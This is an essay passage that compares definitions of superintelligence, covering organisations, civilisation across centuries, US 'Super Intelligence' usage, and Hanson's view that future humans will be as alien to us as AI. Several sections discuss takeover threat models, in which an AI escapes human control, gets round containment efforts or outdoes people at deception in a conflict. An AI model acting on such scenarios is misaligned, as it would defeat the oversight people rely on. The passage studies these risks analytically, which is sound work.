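Civilisation has improved its own thinking, but mostly by changing the methods people use rather than the machinery in the brain that Yudkowsky has in mind. In the late tenth century, Gerbert of Aurillac helped to introduce Arabic numerals to Christian Europe, which eventually made it much easier to multiply large numbers on paper. People can replace a method of arithmetic, but they can't replace the machinery in the brain that learns it. If an intelligence explosion requires a system to improve that machinery, there has been no example of one in the last thousand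 years.

### Efficient relative to whom

The idea of judging a system from the standpoint of a weaker observer also came up in a discussion at AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely effects of advanced AI. The project's *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* proposes studying organisations as cases in which people created systems that outperform individuals and then tried to control them. Its questions include whether any organisation has the features that some researchers expect to cause a catastrophic intelligence explosion and, if so, whether people should expect a catastrophe from organisations too.

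A comment under the page gives Yudkowsky's objection that corporations are not superintelligences because they are neither epistemically nor instrumentally efficient. The wording is almost the same as in his Arbital entry.

The reply accepts that existing corporations are probably far less dangerous than a superintelligence could be, and that they are not instrumentally efficient relative to the best other human institutions, such as markets, which combine the knowledge of many more people. But it describes efficiency as relative, since a system can be efficient relative to one observer and not to another. There might therefore be historical cases in which people tried to constrain an institution that later became efficient relative to them.

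The reply is right about the definition. Arbital defines both kinds of efficiency "relative to you", and the chess program is efficient relative to an amateur but perhaps not to a grandmaster with hours to think. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that corporations are not superintelligences relative to present humanity, which includes the investors who can see the corporations' mistakes. It does not show how corporations compare with one customer, or with the people who wrote their charters a century earlier.

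The reply includes no example of an institution that became efficient relative to its founders, and such examples are hard to find outside narrow domains. For example, a casual gambler cannot expect to set better odds than a large bookmaker, but the bookmaker's clerks, and quite possibly the gambler, could think of ways to run the business better. The reply therefore shows only that a useful precedent could exist.

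A commenter on Arbital's efficiency entry raises a different objection, that efficiency is the wrong place to draw the line. A system smarter than people in every way would certainly raise the problem of control, but so might one smarter in only some ways, and the problem does not change suddenly when the last human advantage disappears. The commenter thinks that asking how to align an organisation with human values is about as reasonable as asking how to align an AI system, and that many solutions to one problem would apply to the other. The commenter still considers the AI problem much more important.

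The response to this comment argues that efficiency should be expected from any system with enough cognitive power, and that it is a simple way to distinguish important superintelligences from much weaker things like corporations. It also concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. If a system can be dangerous before it is efficient, the inefficiency of corporations does not make their record irrelevant, but that record still gives no assurance that the methods that restrained them would restrain something more capable.

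### Ten thousand average physicists

AISafety.info also argues that corporations lack quality superintelligence, because ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. If this is right, some discoveries require an exceptional mind, however many ordinary minds work together.

A simple calculation supports the claim. Suppose each physicist independently proposes one idea, and the quality of the ideas is normally distributed. The best of a hundred ideas averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten thousand about 3.9, so making the group a hundred times larger improves its best idea by less than one and a half standard deviations. If general relativity required an idea five standard deviations above the mean, only about one in 350 groups of ten thousand would produce it. The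 group would also have to recognise the idea as its best, which may be difficult if no member could have had a better one.

But physicists build on each other's work, and Einstein did too. He had the first idea for general relativity in 1907 and finished the theory in 1915. He needed a kind of geometry that mathematicians had already developed, and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him apply it. In November 1915 David Hilbert, who had heard Einstein lecture that summer, was working towards the same equations. Historians still disagree about how close Hilbert came on his own.

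Other physicists, including Richard Feynman, later derived Einstein's equations from a different starting point, the quantum theory of a particle that carries gravity. This suggests that physicists might have arrived at the theory within a few decades without Einstein. But it doesn't show that average physicists could have done it, since Hilbert and Feynman were far from average, and Feynman knew in advance what answer he was looking for.

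Readers of *Superintelligence 5* argued in the comments about whether a larger scientific community produces more Einsteins. One claimed, from his own count, that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, which he thought prevents new work from getting the attention it deserves. Another replied that nobody can invent general relativity twice, and that later scientists face harder problems because earlier ones solved the easy ones. A researcher who had worked on graphene said that each experiment he did in the field had to be much more complicated than the last. The second commenter admitted that several explanations fit the known facts and that he had no evidence to decide between them.

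The example is probably right about ten thousand average physicists, but it is weak evidence about a civilisation because it leaves out the exceptional people a large population will sometimes contain. Einstein was one of them, and other people trained him, developed the geometry he needed and later tested his theory.

General relativity does not make today's civilisation a quality superintelligence relative to the tenth century. To be one, today's civilisation would have to do intellectual work that tenth-century people could not have done in practice, however many of them there were and however long they took. No scholar alive then could have found the theory in a lifetime, but their descendants found it a little over nine hundred years later. If the descendants' work counts, tenth-century people could have found the theory given enough time.

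## Which yardstick the word should use, or whether to drop it

Katja Grace explained her objection to a moving threshold in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*. "Superintelligence" usually means something that greatly outperforms a human, but a collective superintelligence has to greatly outperform existing collectives. These are different levels of ability, and the second keeps rising because collectives have long been improving.

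Bostrom argues in his book that something special, and possibly disastrous, will happen once AI reaches a certain level of intelligence. Grace reasoned that if the level itself is what matters, we should at first sight expect something similar when an organisation reaches it. She could not tell from the early chapters whether Bostrom thought organisations were already superintelligent by the usual definition. She thought a concept that stands for different levels in different cases could hardly play an interesting part in the argument.

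Another member of the reading group replied that Bostrom's definitions were rough and that he was really interested in one scenario, in which people build something other than humanity that vastly outperforms the entire human race at arbitrary tasks and that no rival can resist. The commenter called this an "invincible inhuman singleton". Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a single decision-maker with no rival at its own level.

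If that is the worry, the threshold should rise as humans become more intelligent. An AI system of 2100 that was far cleverer than the humans of 2014 but much less clever than the humans of 2100 would pose no such danger. Similarly, an ironclad warship of the 1860s could have destroyed a wooden fleet from Nelson's day, but its military value depended on whether rival navies had ironclads too, and by 1900 it was obsolete.

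The commenter also thought it mattered that the system comes from outside humanity, or at least from outside some privileged part of it. This is why Bostrom says little about humanity gradually becoming more capable. Wal-Mart and South Korea have more general ability than any living person, but neither seems likely to overpower all its rivals or improve itself explosively.

Grace asked why not, since other things that reach superhuman intelligence are supposed to improve themselves explosively. The commenter suggested ways an organisation might pull ahead, such as finding a drug that made its staff much cleverer, but each would work only if rivals could not or would not copy it. Grace answered that this was a separate question, because an organisation could become far more intelligent even if its rivals kept up. The usual arguments for an intelligence explosion contain nothing about software,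 so anyone who expects one from AI but not from organisations needs to explain the difference. She did not think such explanations were hard to find. One is Yudkowsky's point that a company cannot rewrite its employees' brains.

The reply deals well with the date but less well with Grace's complaint about different kinds of entity. Coming from outside humanity and having no effective rivals are not forms of intelligence, so an argument that depends on them should state them separately. They also limit what a comparison with the past can show, because however far today's humanity surpasses the humanity of 1300, nobody in 1300 had to resist us.

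### All of humanity acting together

One way to answer Grace's complaint is to apply the same test to every kind of entity. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) makes Bostrom's phrase about greatly exceeding human performance more precise by requiring a superintelligence to do better than all of humanity could if people coordinated globally, without help from other advanced AI.

The condition about coordination sets the standard well above present-day humanity, because people spend much of their effort working against each other. The condition about AI keeps the standard fixed. Without it, a system could stop being superintelligent because a competitor released a better one and people started using it.

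Under Ngo's test, a group can count as a superintelligence. He expects that AI systems might reach that level partly by copying themselves, cooperating and learning from one another, much as human societies have done. He adds that they might improve their own training, a method that societies mostly lack. The standard would still rise as humanity improved, but it would no longer depend on the kind of thing being tested, so a company, a brain emulation and a million copies of a program would all face the same one.

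Nobody can run the test, because humanity has never coordinated globally on most of the tasks in question, so we can only guess how well it would do. The test would also be a poor warning of danger. A system that could do the work of ten million well-organised experts might fall short of all humanity acting together, yet it could outclass any actual government, whose rivals would not necessarily help.

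Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, judges AI systems by what they could replace. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he objects to calling AGI "human-level AI" because the phrase doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. He defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans, and superintelligence as a highly superhuman version of it. He expects superintelligence could run hundreds of times faster than people, keep far more in mind at once and form groups that work better than human groups. It could therefore supplant companies, nations or civilisation as a whole, as well as individuals.

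A system that could replace an insurance company might be nowhere near replacing civilisation, so Aguirre's description covers a range of levels, while Ngo's picks out one. Aguirre's description has the advantage of being observable, because people would easily notice an insurance company that no longer needed its staff.

*From AGI to ASI* restated the joint standard in 2026. Its hypothetical group of experts, recruited from the whole population, is perhaps slightly easier to beat than Ngo's version of humanity, because it doesn't include everybody. But both standards assume ideal cooperation, which no real group has achieved.

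### Better than each person, or than everyone together

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set a lower bar in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They use the word for a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering (choosing actions that bring about a desired result). They leave aside problems with little room to improve on human performance.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a similar definition in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He calls an AI superintelligent if it is far better than any human expert at basically any cognitive task where such superiority is possible, a condition that excludes noughts and crosses. He adds that a system can qualify without being as powerful as the laws of nature allow, and he calls one that only just meets the definition a "minimal superintelligence". He mostly has this kind in mind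 when he asks whether people could use such systems safely.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is harder to classify. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as systems that could significantly outperform "all humans" on essentially all cognitive tasks.

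"All humans" can mean each human or all of them jointly. A weightlifter may lift more than all the other people in a gym, meaning more than any one of them, but less than they could lift together. On the first reading, the ban would apply to a system that beat the best mathematician at mathematics, the best lawyer at law and so on. On the second, developers could build that system, and the ban would apply only to one that outperformed the whole human race working together. The first reading is more natural in English and more cautious.

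The two readings may differ less for software than for people. Once a program is better than the best expert in each field, its developers can run as many copies as their computers allow, whereas a company cannot copy its best engineer. An individual yardstick may therefore work reasonably well as a warning about AI, even though it would be a poor guide to the abilities of human groups. How long it takes to go from outperforming individual experts to outperforming groups would depend on the cost of computing and on how well the copies work together.

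### What the word means in Washington

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Oddly, a system that only matches human performance could qualify, although most researchers would call it AGI.

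The executive branch has gone further and removed the comparison. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a guide to the order by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term for now means the same as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute. The statute's definition covers machine-based systems, including spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set.

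According to Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), the order justifies the change on the grounds that today's frontier systems go well beyond what people envisioned when they coined "artificial intelligence" decades ago. This compares machines with what people expected then, rather than with what people could do then. The historical claim is also doubtful. When John McCarthy and three colleagues used the term in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop, they conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, which no system has yet clearly achieved.

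Trump gave a simpler reason at the signing. He considered "superior" and "supreme" but thought "super" was "the best word of all" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). In *'Super Intelligence'* (Defense One), Croxton (2026) describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls on their models, a team that checks the controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee. IANS and Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* both go through these commitments, but neither mentions a definition of the term. The order, by contrast, gave the president's science adviser until late November 2026 to propose a definition, which only Congress can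 enact, and to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of AI.

The current official American definition includes a chess program that Bostrom used as an example of something that is not superintelligent, and it excludes every human society.

### Systems that do superintelligent things

Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a lot of people want a crisp definition of superintelligence. Some critics would rather stop using the word.

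The engineer Eric Drexler objects to the noun "a superintelligence" because it suggests that intelligence is a thing, like a mind, while he considers it a property, like skill at prediction. He prefers to speak of systems that perform tasks at a superintelligent level. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he describes how AI could develop as a large collection of services, each good at some range of tasks. Some services would help develop new ones, so the collection could improve quickly without containing any agent that has goals.

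Drexler's wording suits civilisation and does not require us to decide whether civilisation is a mind. Compared with the physicians of 1300, modern medicine treats infected wounds at a superintelligent level, while modern parents probably console a crying child about as well as their ancestors did.

Ngo doubts that building separate services will be enough to develop AI fully. He compares Drexler's picture with the way people harnessed electricity, which has countless uses, although engineers have to work out each one. The alternative is a system that learns general skills and applies them to tasks nobody trained it for. Humans do this when they reuse skills such as abstraction at work, where evolution and childhood prepared them for very little of what they do. Ngo saw early signs of the same ability in GPT-2, a language model that learned to predict the next word in a text and then set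 records on other language tasks without special training for them. If one system carries most of the relevant skills from task to task, a noun for that system is useful.

Later language models partly support both Ngo and Drexler. They are general in the way Ngo expected, and a single model can translate a contract or correct a computer program. But Drexler points out that they fit badly into a theory about agents, since a model can imitate many characters with different aims without clearly having aims of its own. Developers may settle the disagreement by what they choose to build. Aguirre observed in 2025 that the major companies were putting vast resources into making their systems more autonomous.

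### Power instead of intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the "intelligence" in "superintelligence". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that people who worry about superintelligence are really worried about power, the ability to change the world to suit one's aims. Intelligence is hard to define and may not lie on a single scale, while power is easier to recognise and is what would make a machine dangerous.

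Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the same comparison that Bostrom makes. Modern humans differ very little biologically from ancient ones, but technology has given them the power to alter the planet's climate, so in a sense they are superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology. Narayanan and Kapoor find this encouraging because humans became vastly more powerful by acquiring better tools, and AI is another tool. In their view, the task is to keep people in control of it, with the kinds of oversight that already apply to other dangerous equipment.

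If we care about power, the physician from Bologna was right to be impressed, even though he found the people in the street ordinary. But power is a poor guide to what happens next. Someone who inherits a shipping company has more power than an engineer who knows how to design better ships, but knowing about the engineer is more useful for predicting who will have the best ships in twenty years. A capable AI system might have no power at all on the day its developers switch it on. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people should then prevent it from acquiring any. How hard that is depends partly on how good the system is at getting round their efforts, and that depends on its intelligence.

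The comparison with ancient humans also omits whether a technology can act on plans of its own. Spears and steam engines made their owners more powerful but could not do this. The comparison is reassuring if AI systems remain like these tools in this respect, but people who fear superintelligence expect that they won't.

### Whether anything could be to us as we are to chimpanzees

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea of a quality superintelligence for a different reason. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to come to understand anything that anyone can understand. Any ordinary computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and he thinks explanation works the same way. In his view, humans have this universal ability and chimpanzees don't, and there is no higher level for a machine to reach. A machine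 might be faster or have more memory, but people can use tools to gain both.

On this view, the people of 1300 knew different things from us but could have learned anything we can. The woman from the tenth century is a good example for Deutsch because she could learn how an air conditioner works with the brain she already has, if someone explained it to her.

But Bostrom's definition is about what humans can do in practice, and there the argument is weaker. A person with a pencil can carry out the steps of any computer program, but at one step a second without rest, he would need almost 32 years to do what a processor running at a billion steps a second does in one second. In the 1970s mathematicians worked out that they could prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, by checking a very large number of cases. They understood the method but had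 to leave the checking to a computer.

Understanding may run into the same limit. Suppose a machine's plan has a million steps, and a person can follow each one. After checking them all, he may still be unable to say why the plan works, because he cannot keep enough of it in mind. Deutsch could answer that a better explanation would make the plan shorter, as good theories often do. Nobody knows whether a short enough explanation always exists, and even if one does, an opponent may act on the plan before anyone finds it.

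Deutsch may be right that no machine could be permanently beyond human understanding, but that would offer little protection. A rival that thinks the same sort of thoughts as humans a million times faster could win without having a single thought that humans are incapable of understanding.

### A capacity that amplifies itself

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, showed in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a definition of intelligence. It needs a "self-amplifying" cognitive capacity, where increasing the capacity at least proportionally increases a system's ability to create other systems that have it. Skill at designing AI systems would be an obvious candidate.

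Suppose that each generation of systems designs a next generation with 10 per cent more of the capacity. After fifty generations, the capacity is about 117 times its starting level. If instead the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5 and so on, the capacity never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. An explosion can therefore happen only if the gains do not shrink too fast and no outside obstacle stops the process.

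The self-amplifying capacity also has to affect something that people care about. Chalmers's condition is that increases in this capacity tend to increase some other capacity. A reader in Grace's group noted that the second capacity might be the ability to cause human extinction. A system could then be dangerous even if it was not much like a human and did badly on standard intelligence tests.

This answers Grace better than any of the definitions does. It gives a reason to expect something special and explains why that reason might apply to one system and not another. It does not exclude organisations by definition, since a company would count if its improvements to itself made it correspondingly better at making further improvements.

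It is less clear which system has the capacity. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding discusses an observation by the technologist and writer Ramez Naam that companies such as Intel already improve themselves by using their own technology to design better technology. Naam adds that negative feedback tends to slow such growth. Vinding argues that even a giant company is a tiny part of the world economy and depends on it entirely. Intel uses computers to design chips, but it doesn't grow its engineers' food or build the roads they drive to work on.

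If Vinding is right, the world economy may be the smallest thing that can produce a better version of itself. Civilisation would then have had a self-amplifying capacity for a long time, and an AI system that designs its successor would have only part of one, because it still needs factories and power stations. That is a reason to expect slower progress than in Chalmers's simplest case, but not to expect none. An AI system could use existing factories, as Intel does, and design work could speed up a great deal before the factories became the limit.

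### Five candidates

The table applies four of these definitions to five candidates. The first column is the individual test of Yudkowsky, Soares and Carlsmith, the second is Ngo's joint test, the third is Chalmers's capacity, and the fourth is official American usage in the autumn of 2026. The individual and joint tests compare candidates with living people, except in the row about 1300, where the comparison is with the people of 1300.

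| Candidate | Far better than any one person at nearly every cognitive task | Better than all of humanity acting together | Better at improving itself as it improves | "Super Intelligence" in US official usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large aircraft maker | No. It designs far better airliners than any one person could, but plays chess no better than its best player. | No. Its staff are a tiny part of humanity. | Slightly. Better design tools help it to make still better ones, but it buys most of its computers from others. | No. It is not a machine. |
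| Humanity today, against one living person | No. It is far ahead in science and engineering, but writes novels only as well as its best novelist. | No. It cannot outperform itself. | Yes. People use computers to design better computers. | No. It is not a machine. |
| Humanity today, against humanity in 1300 | Not quite. It beats any physician or astronomer of 1300, but perhaps not the best preacher. | Open. It is far ahead in medicine and engineering, but a perfectly coordinated world of 1300 might have kept the peace better. | Yes. It also starts with printing, laboratories and computers. | No. It is not a machine. |
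| One human mind, run a thousand times faster | It depends on the mind. Speed helps where time is short, but may not supply talent. | No. It does the yearly work of a few thousand people. | Perhaps. It could study how to run itself faster, but others would have to make the chips. | Probably, if it runs on a computer. |
| A leading AI model of late 2026 | No. It is faster than people and knows more, but is still worse at some tasks. | No. It fails the easier test against individuals. | Partly. It helps its developers to build its successor. | Yes, as is a spam filter. |

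Several of these verdicts are debatable. A mind that ran a thousand times faster without sleeping would do a thousand years of thinking in a year, or about 4,400 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. That is much less than the world's millions of researchers do in a year. But the fast mind would be much better than a few thousand employees at work in which each step depends on the last. In chess at one second a move, it would have the equivalent of nearly seventeen minutes to think, though an average player given that long for each move would probably still lose to the world champion.

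Carlsmith's definition has a strange consequence because it counts an accurate emulation of a human brain as a human rather than an AI. If the fast mind is an emulation, it can't be a superintelligent AI. It would also be one of the humans whom a superintelligent AI has to outperform, so switching it on would sharply raise the standard.

The verdict on the AI model is the one most likely to change soon, and some people already reject it. *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that such models have passed the threshold, because they read and write human languages, do mathematics, write software and apply patterns from enormous amounts of text, with the speed and memory of a computer. The essay observes that a century ago people would have counted rapid calculation and a good memory as part of intelligence, but that they stopped once machines had both, and kept the word for whatever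 machines still couldn't do. The threshold would therefore move even if human abilities stayed the same, because people change which abilities count as intelligence, which is a reason Grace didn't mention.

The essay grants that the models are "jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others. But humans are also jagged compared with other animals. According to the essay, chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and are better at game theory, so on a very strict reading of "nearly every cognitive task", humans might not count as superintelligent relative to chimpanzees.

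Chimpanzees' advantages over us don't make them safe from us, because those advantages give them no control over what happens to their forests. Danger depends on who is better at the tasks that decide a conflict, such as planning, inventing tools, and persuading or deceiving others. A system might be far better than people at those tasks and still fail the individual test because it was bad at something that doesn't matter in a conflict, so the "no" in the AI model's row is less reassuring than it looks.

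The same applies to civilisation. Whether it is a superintelligence relative to 1300 may depend on preaching and peacekeeping, but a modern army could have conquered a medieval country without being better at preaching. The most useful yardstick for an argument about danger is the people who would have to resist the system, at the time they would have to resist it and with the coordination they could actually manage. An earlier date is a good yardstick for how far humanity has come, as long as the speaker names it.

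## The view that future humans would be as alien to us as AI

A later society can differ from an earlier one in its values as well as its abilities. The physician from Bologna might admire a heart surgeon's work but be appalled to learn that she had no religion and had put her elderly father in a home. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks such differences will soon become so large that anyone who fears the values of future AI systems should fear those of future humans about as much.

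He set out the argument in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It has three premises:

1. Humans are culturally plastic, which means that people with much the same biology can grow up to live by very different customs and values.
2. Cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly tracked changes in technology and the economy.
3. Those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

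Hanson concludes that our descendants will soon have very different values from ours, whether or not anyone builds AI. In the language of AI safety, they will be "unaligned" with us. If the change comes quickly enough, people alive now will come into conflict with these descendants, who will be more powerful.

He grants three differences between this future and the scenario that worries many people most, in which a single AI system rapidly improves itself, takes over the world and kills everyone. First, engineers make the descendants in that scenario from hardware and mathematics, while the descendants in his future have parents, though he doubts that this matters much. Second, the AI scenario assumes much faster change, which he finds implausible. Third, one system takes over instead of a whole world changing together, so the property rights of obsolete humans are less likely to survive.

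The evidence for the first premise comes from anthropology. Hanson's *AI Vs. Human Value Drift* (2026) gives the Aztecs as an example of how alien human values can be. Many people who worry about AI tell him that kindness is part of human DNA, and that DNA changes too slowly to matter for centuries. Hanson answers that culture now sets most human behaviour, including values.

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases three conversations in which Hanson defended these ideas. Katja Grace suggested that a core of human values, such as enjoying happiness, may have changed little even as customs changed. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said he would be mostly content with a future galaxy based on the values of China in 2000 BC. If many people feel as he does, the past shows that human values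 vary a lot, but not that they vary enough to make a future worthless to us.

### How much change one lifetime would hold

In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson suggests that people might live through changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years. If change ran fifty times faster than it does today, for example, an eighty-year lifetime would hold as much of it as 4,000 years at the present rate. Four thousand years ago was the Bronze Age, so one might picture somebody who grows up under the pharaohs and has a smartphone in old age.

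That picture is too mild, because change was much slower for most of those 4,000 years. Hanson measures the pace by how long the world economy takes to double. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, he says doubling took about a thousand years a few centuries ago and takes twenty years now. If growth sped up another fiftyfold, doubling would take 0.4 years, or about five months. The table shows how many doublings these figures imply, with a rough guess for the years from 1700 to 1875.

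| Period | Years for the economy to double | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 8000 BC to 1700 | 1,000 | about 10 |
| 1700 to 1875 | falling | perhaps 2 |
| 1875 to 2025 | 20 | 7 or 8 |
| A decade at fifty times today's rate | 0.4 | 25 |
| An eighty-year lifetime at fifty times today's rate | 0.4 | 200 |

By this count, one decade would contain more doublings than the last 10,000 years, and changes equal to those since the Bronze Age would take little more than five years. A lifetime at that pace would contain more doublings than the whole human past.

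However, the period of very fast growth would probably be short, and it could not last a lifetime. An economy that doubled 200 times would be about 10⁶⁰ times its present size, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

The second premise is also doubtful if it means that culture changes in proportion to the economy. Growth has already sped up fiftyfold between the farming era and today. Somebody born in 1945 has lived through about four doublings of the economy, which would have taken 4,000 years in the farming era. If culture had kept pace, that person would have seen values change as much as they did between 2300 BC and 1700, a period in which Buddhism, Christianity and Islam began and spread across continents. Attitudes to women, sex and religion have changed a great deal in many countries since 1945, but probably not by that much.

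Hanson says only that the rates "roughly" match, so his argument can hold even if the connection is looser. If culture sped up fivefold when the economy sped up fiftyfold, an 80-year lifetime would include 400 years of cultural change at today's rate. Old people would find the young very foreign, though perhaps not as foreign as a machine with arbitrary goals.

### Hanson's later work on cultural drift

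Hanson has since come to think that cultural change is a danger in itself. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk in which he called it "a really big fundamental problem" and said it scared him.

*Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car. The driver can stay on the road only if he can see and steer quickly enough for the car's speed and the bends ahead. In this analogy, natural selection keeps a culture on the road, and it needs a variety of cultures, some pressure that eliminates the bad ones, and surroundings that do not change too fast.

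Hanson thinks the world met these conditions three hundred years ago. It had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, all reluctant to change. When one adopted harmful habits, it soon fell to war, famine or disease, and its neighbours replaced it. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now hardly ever die. The economy also changes quickly, and people admire activists who change moral norms for reasons that have little to do with whether a society will last.

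His clearest example of the result is falling fertility. He says births worldwide peaked in 2016 and expects world population to start falling in about thirty years. Small religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number every twenty years, might eventually replace the present civilisation.

"Drift" in this sense means change that makes a culture less able to survive, which is different from change that people would reject after learning the facts and thinking it through. A cruel custom might help a society survive even if people had excellent reasons to give it up. Hanson lists democracy and gender equality among the features that could disappear unless people can combine them with habits that keep a culture going.

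The later work also weakens the claim that our descendants will be alien with or without AI. The 2023 argument depends on growth speeding up fiftyfold, but *Our Big Oops* projects that on current trends the world economy will peak and then decline, and innovation will stop. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that human-level AI, or emulations of human brains, will arrive before civilisation falls, because competition among them could produce cultures that last. A reader objected that the obvious way for an AI culture to adapt would be to cut humans out.

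On Hanson's own account, the great acceleration probably depends on machines that think. Without them, values would keep changing at about the present pace, and most people alive today would die before meeting descendants they found monstrous. *AI is Acceleration* says that most problems people have with AI are really problems with the future, which AI may bring sooner. But bringing that future sooner is a serious matter for people who would otherwise have died before it arrived.

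### Carlsmith's reply

Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it, or treating it as dangerous because it is different. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the charge (*Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*), people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or seize their property, and more likely to have values that would leave the future with almost nothing of worth. Hanson thinks they are wrong about both, so he attributes the extra fear to prejudice. He argues that AIs will be more like us than people expect, and that future humans will be less like us.

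In his first argument, Hanson expects companies to build AIs that think and act roughly like humans, because such AIs will fit most easily into jobs that humans do now. Carlsmith thinks it is a big step from fitting into the economy to having values like ours. A dishonest employee, for example, can fit into an office for years. Hanson now adds that today's language models seem more law-abiding than most people, and suggests asking one about its values. The answer would be weak evidence, since developers train models to give acceptable answers.

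Hanson also expects law to restrain AIs as it restrains people. Carlsmith objects that the law might not protect humans once AIs hold most of the power to enforce it.

The argument about future humans interests Carlsmith more. Suppose Hanson is right that human values will drift until our descendants are like "paperclippers" to us, a name from a thought experiment about an AI that wants only to turn everything into paperclips. Anyone who cares about the future should then want more influence over it, and would still have reason to worry about AI.

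People can influence future values without brainwashing anyone, and can leave room for moral progress when they do. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to maximise paperclips. Someone diverts it to another button, which instead creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. This doesn't brainwash Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith adds that AI training is a harder case, since it changes an existing mind instead of choosing which mind to create.

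Hanson accepts the main argument of people who fear AI and calls himself a "human doomer", but he opposes regulating AI because he thinks the world's governments are not good enough to make that a sensible bet. His best answer, as Lantz paraphrases it, is that controlling future values would require some form of global government, which might hold back change for ever and keep humanity from leaving the solar system. He would rather have strange descendants than take that risk. Mowshowitz sees the same danger but would accept it to avoid an AI that destroys everything of value.

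Carlsmith and Hanson could both be right, since the future might be terrible by our standards and trying to control it might make it worse. If so, they disagree about policy mostly because they disagree about whether anyone can guide the future well, and comparing AIs with our descendants does little to settle that.

In his next essay, Carlsmith sees a danger in wanting to steer the future. Yudkowsky has argued that the future may lose nearly all its worth if a very powerful agent pursues values even slightly different from ours. His example is beings who never get bored and so repeat one perfect experience for ever. But Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with such a future. By this reasoning they are paperclippers too, and perhaps everyone other than the person reasoning this way is as well.

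Carlsmith concludes that part of the problem comes from imagining anyone with unlimited power. People with different values live together now partly because none of them can dictate to all the rest. A balance of power could therefore provide some of the protection that people expect from shared values, but only if those who need it keep some power of their own.

### What Aristotle would say

Hanson says we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix the values of later generations. Carlsmith thinks this proves little, because almost anyone is glad that the process that created them did not aim to create someone with different values. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we had not interfered.

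He therefore proposes asking the Greeks whether, after learning the facts and thinking the matter through, they would be glad that they had not made our values more like their own. His example is Aristotle, who defended slavery. The traditional answer is that Aristotle would come to agree with us if we could explain why nobody is by nature another person's property. In that case, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

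Part of Aristotle's defence of slavery does look open to correction. In the *Politics* he claims that some people are natural slaves because they can follow reasoning but cannot deliberate for themselves. We could introduce him to Epictetus, who was born into slavery some four centuries later and became a philosopher whose lectures Roman aristocrats travelled to hear. Aristotle also thought that households needed slaves, but he remarked that masters would not need them if shuttles could weave by themselves, and we could show him a power loom that does this.

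Aristotle had already heard some of the case against slavery. He reports that some people thought it contrary to nature because only law makes one man a slave and another free, but he was not persuaded. He also believed that superiors should rule inferiors, and that men should rule women. If he valued rank for its own sake, learning about Epictetus, a slave who became a philosopher, and about looms that run without slaves would not be enough to change his mind.

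Slavery is also a favourable example, because almost everyone today is sure the Greeks were wrong about it. In conversation with Mowshowitz, Hanson listed changes that ancient people might never accept. We have stopped worshipping their gods, we show less respect to elders and family lines, and we care more about romance than duty to the family. Mowshowitz replied that much ancient worship was a kind of bargain, so a Greek who learned that Apollo did nothing for him would not mind giving it up. This seems true of a farmer who prayed for rain, but less so of someone who thought honouring the gods was what decent people did.

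Aristotle would probably approve of some changes and still deplore others. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be once they had thought about it. Whether reasoning caused much of the change is a historical question, and Hanson denies that it did.

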